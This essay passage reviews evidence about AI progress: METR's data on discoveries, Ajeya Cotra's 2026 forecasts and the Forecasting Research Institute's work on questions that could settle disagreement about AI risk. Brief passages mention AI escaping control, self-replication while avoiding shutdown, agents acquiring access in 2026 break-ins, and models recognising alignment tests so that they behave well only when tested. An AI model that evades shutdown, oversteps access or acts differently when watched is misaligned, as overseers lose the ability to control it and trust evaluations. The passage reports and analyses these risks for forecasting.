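The comparison does not settle the shape of the curve, on which the original *AI 2027* dates depended heavily. Two straight lines mean growth changed pace once and was steady before and after, but several curves that keep bending upwards predicted individual metrics about as well.

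#### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

In August Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a similar change in the world's output of discoveries. Their note, METR's *Q* (2026), collects public records of software vulnerabilities, solved mathematics problems and improved algorithms. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and the researchers expect that some mistakes remain.

| Public record | 2025 | 2026 |
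|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv, per month | 368 on average | 743 in July |

Vulnerability discovery had clearly accelerated, but attacks had grown much less. One database recorded 10% more exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year, while disclosures rose 45%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so this gap may close. Mathematical progress had probably sped up too, but this is hard to measure because paper counts don't track discovery well and the famous lists of open problems are short.

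Surprisingly, seven long-running records of algorithmic progress, including the speed of training a small language model and the strength of a chess program, showed no clear acceleration. A computer can easily check whether an algorithm is faster, so on the narrow view one would expect a speed-up here too. METR suggests several explanations: people may have spent far more money searching for vulnerabilities than for better algorithms, some kinds of problem may be harder for models than others, and AI companies may be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret. Where AI speeds up discovery evidently depends on more than whether results can be checked.

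Results from the autumn made part of this picture out of date. One of the seven records was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI then lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large. As of August, people had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems and AI had solved none. By the end of November, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis.

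These results refute the view that language models could not produce major discoveries. They do less to separate the two views, because a computer can check a formal proof. Evidence about output that cannot be checked automatically would be more informative, but there is less of it and it is older. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) compared academic papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Mathematical theorems had no fewer errors, and papers did not seem to contain more results. Output per author had risen, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. The analysis dates from June, before the autumn's discoveries.

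A study listed in METR's *Notes* offers a more direct comparison because it pairs a checkable score with an expert's judgement of the same work. In March, METR asked the maintainers of software projects to judge AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half. Repeating the study with current models would be an easy way to test the two views. The results would favour the narrow view if models passed more tests but maintainers still rejected half of what passed, and the general view if rejections fell without special training.

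### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon, up from just under five, and 169 for Epoch's capabilities index, up from 154. Cotra also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by then and five that it probably would not, and expected four of the five predictions in each list to be correct.

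| | Probably possible by the end of 2026 | Probably still not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top theory journal |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Organise a wedding for 100 guests |
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Match a top player at a complex new game, without having read guides to it |

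The autumn's proofs have made the forecast about theory papers out of date. Planning a wedding is a better test of the two views, because caterers answer late, guests change their minds, and no program can score the result. The new game tests AI in an unfamiliar domain, provided that developers keep guides to it out of the training data. If the narrow view is right, AI should complete the harder mathematics task well before it can plan the wedding or master the game.

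The errors in Cotra's forecasts for 2025 are a small piece of evidence against the narrow view. Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting about $17 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Revenue is a rough measure of how useful customers find AI, so usefulness did not lag behind benchmark scores as critics might expect. Cotra suspects the starting figure was too low, which may explain part of the revenue error.

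The horizon forecast held for about a month, until METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours. Going from 12 hours to 100 takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months, which was the recent pace. METR's old tasks could not measure horizons that long, so even a correct guess would have been hard to confirm.

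Cotra also argued that the measured horizon could shoot up to very long tasks without any improvement in agents' ability to plan over a year. Someone fixing a bug has to keep the whole problem in mind, and nobody can usefully split an hour of that work among ten people. But a team can divide most projects that would take one person a year into pieces that each take a few weeks. If agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably, a manager agent might complete a much larger project by handing out pieces to other agents and keeping good records.

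Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months. But the possibility makes a completed year-long project ambiguous evidence unless observers also know who divided up the work and whether the agents noticed when the original division stopped making sense.

The January post also gives probabilities for more extreme outcomes by the end of 2026.

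| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research at the leading company | 10% |
| AI outperforms the top human expert in every domain | 5% |
| AI systems could survive and multiply if all humans died | 2.5% |
| AI escapes human control and could withstand even the US military | 0.5% |

Cotra thinks the later outcomes would come mainly through automated research. Even if AI automated research during the year, the chance of uncontrollable AI by December would be only about one in 20, partly because little of the year would be left. After Opus 4.6, Cotra still put the chance of automated research at 10%, but no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out.

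### Questions that would change people's minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament by asking people who disagreed to help find decisive evidence. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Participants and staff suggested about 250 questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change someone's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute collected forecasts on the best 33.

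Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, rate a question by its value of information, which is how much its answer would change a person's belief on average. An event that would transform someone's view scores badly if that person thinks it will almost certainly not happen. Each participant's numbers have to satisfy

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + \big(1 - P(C)\big)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

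where $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the event in the question. The table gives the institute's own example of a fairly informative question for each kind of participant. The two questions need not be the same.

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe before the answer | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
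| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |

At least half of each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would occur. No single question explained more than about 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Agents demonstrated part of this ability in the 2026 break-ins by acquiring access, but nobody showed that they could survive a determined attempt to remove them.

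Several questions together might close more of the gap. If ten questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, they would close 40% of it. The true figure would probably be lower because the answers would be related. The institute did not ask how participants would react to several surprises at once.

Evidence that AI is becoming more capable bears on a point where the two groups largely agreed. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. Learning that AI could write academic articles and code popular apps by itself would hardly have changed the median person's view in either group. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried and 2450 for the sceptics.

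The result is modest partly because someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect, with more than 10% probability, to raise that estimate above 1%. The participants may also have missed better questions. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, found that finding good questions is hard for AI as well. They asked eight language models to propose informative questions about 293 events traded on a prediction market, and measured how far prices moved when the answers arrived. Even the best models, all since superseded, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random.

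Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points, while the worried group's fell by five, partly because governments had begun to take AI risk seriously. Modest movement is common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, and 41% said the matter was complicated.

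In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, using language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect, such as whether people could recover from a failure, but seldom about present facts. A new benchmark score is a present fact, so both sides can accept it and still disagree about the risk.

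### Evidence that comes late or stays inside companies

The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would therefore favour the experts by a factor of nine, but a no would hardly favour either group, because both thought it very likely. The answer will also come after the dates in the shortest forecasts.

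Companies already hold much of the best evidence on AI research. Sarma and colleagues name internal productivity figures and records of code changes as the most informative data, and propose that companies share them with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium. METR's visit to Anthropic was a step toward such sharing, despite the redactions. Outsiders cannot always replace company data with their own tests, because at least one developer, Anthropic, has limited how much a public model will help with building frontier AI.

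Models may also recognise tests of tendency as tests. METR researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a temptation looks planted. A badly aligned model that recognises an alignment test may be almost as likely to behave well as a well-aligned one, in which case, by Bayes' rule, good behaviour is only weak evidence of alignment.

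Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider long timelines. Their examples are AI that completes multiweek software projects by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 arguably met the first condition when it rebuilt a program, a task that Epoch thinks would take an engineer weeks. The second may be close to being met, since Anthropic reports that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development by August, under human supervision. Both conditions are good warnings that AI research is speeding up. A government that wanted to know whether AI's planning ability had become general would need another trigger, such as an agent that runs a long project in an unfamiliar field while a well-funded team tries to stop it.
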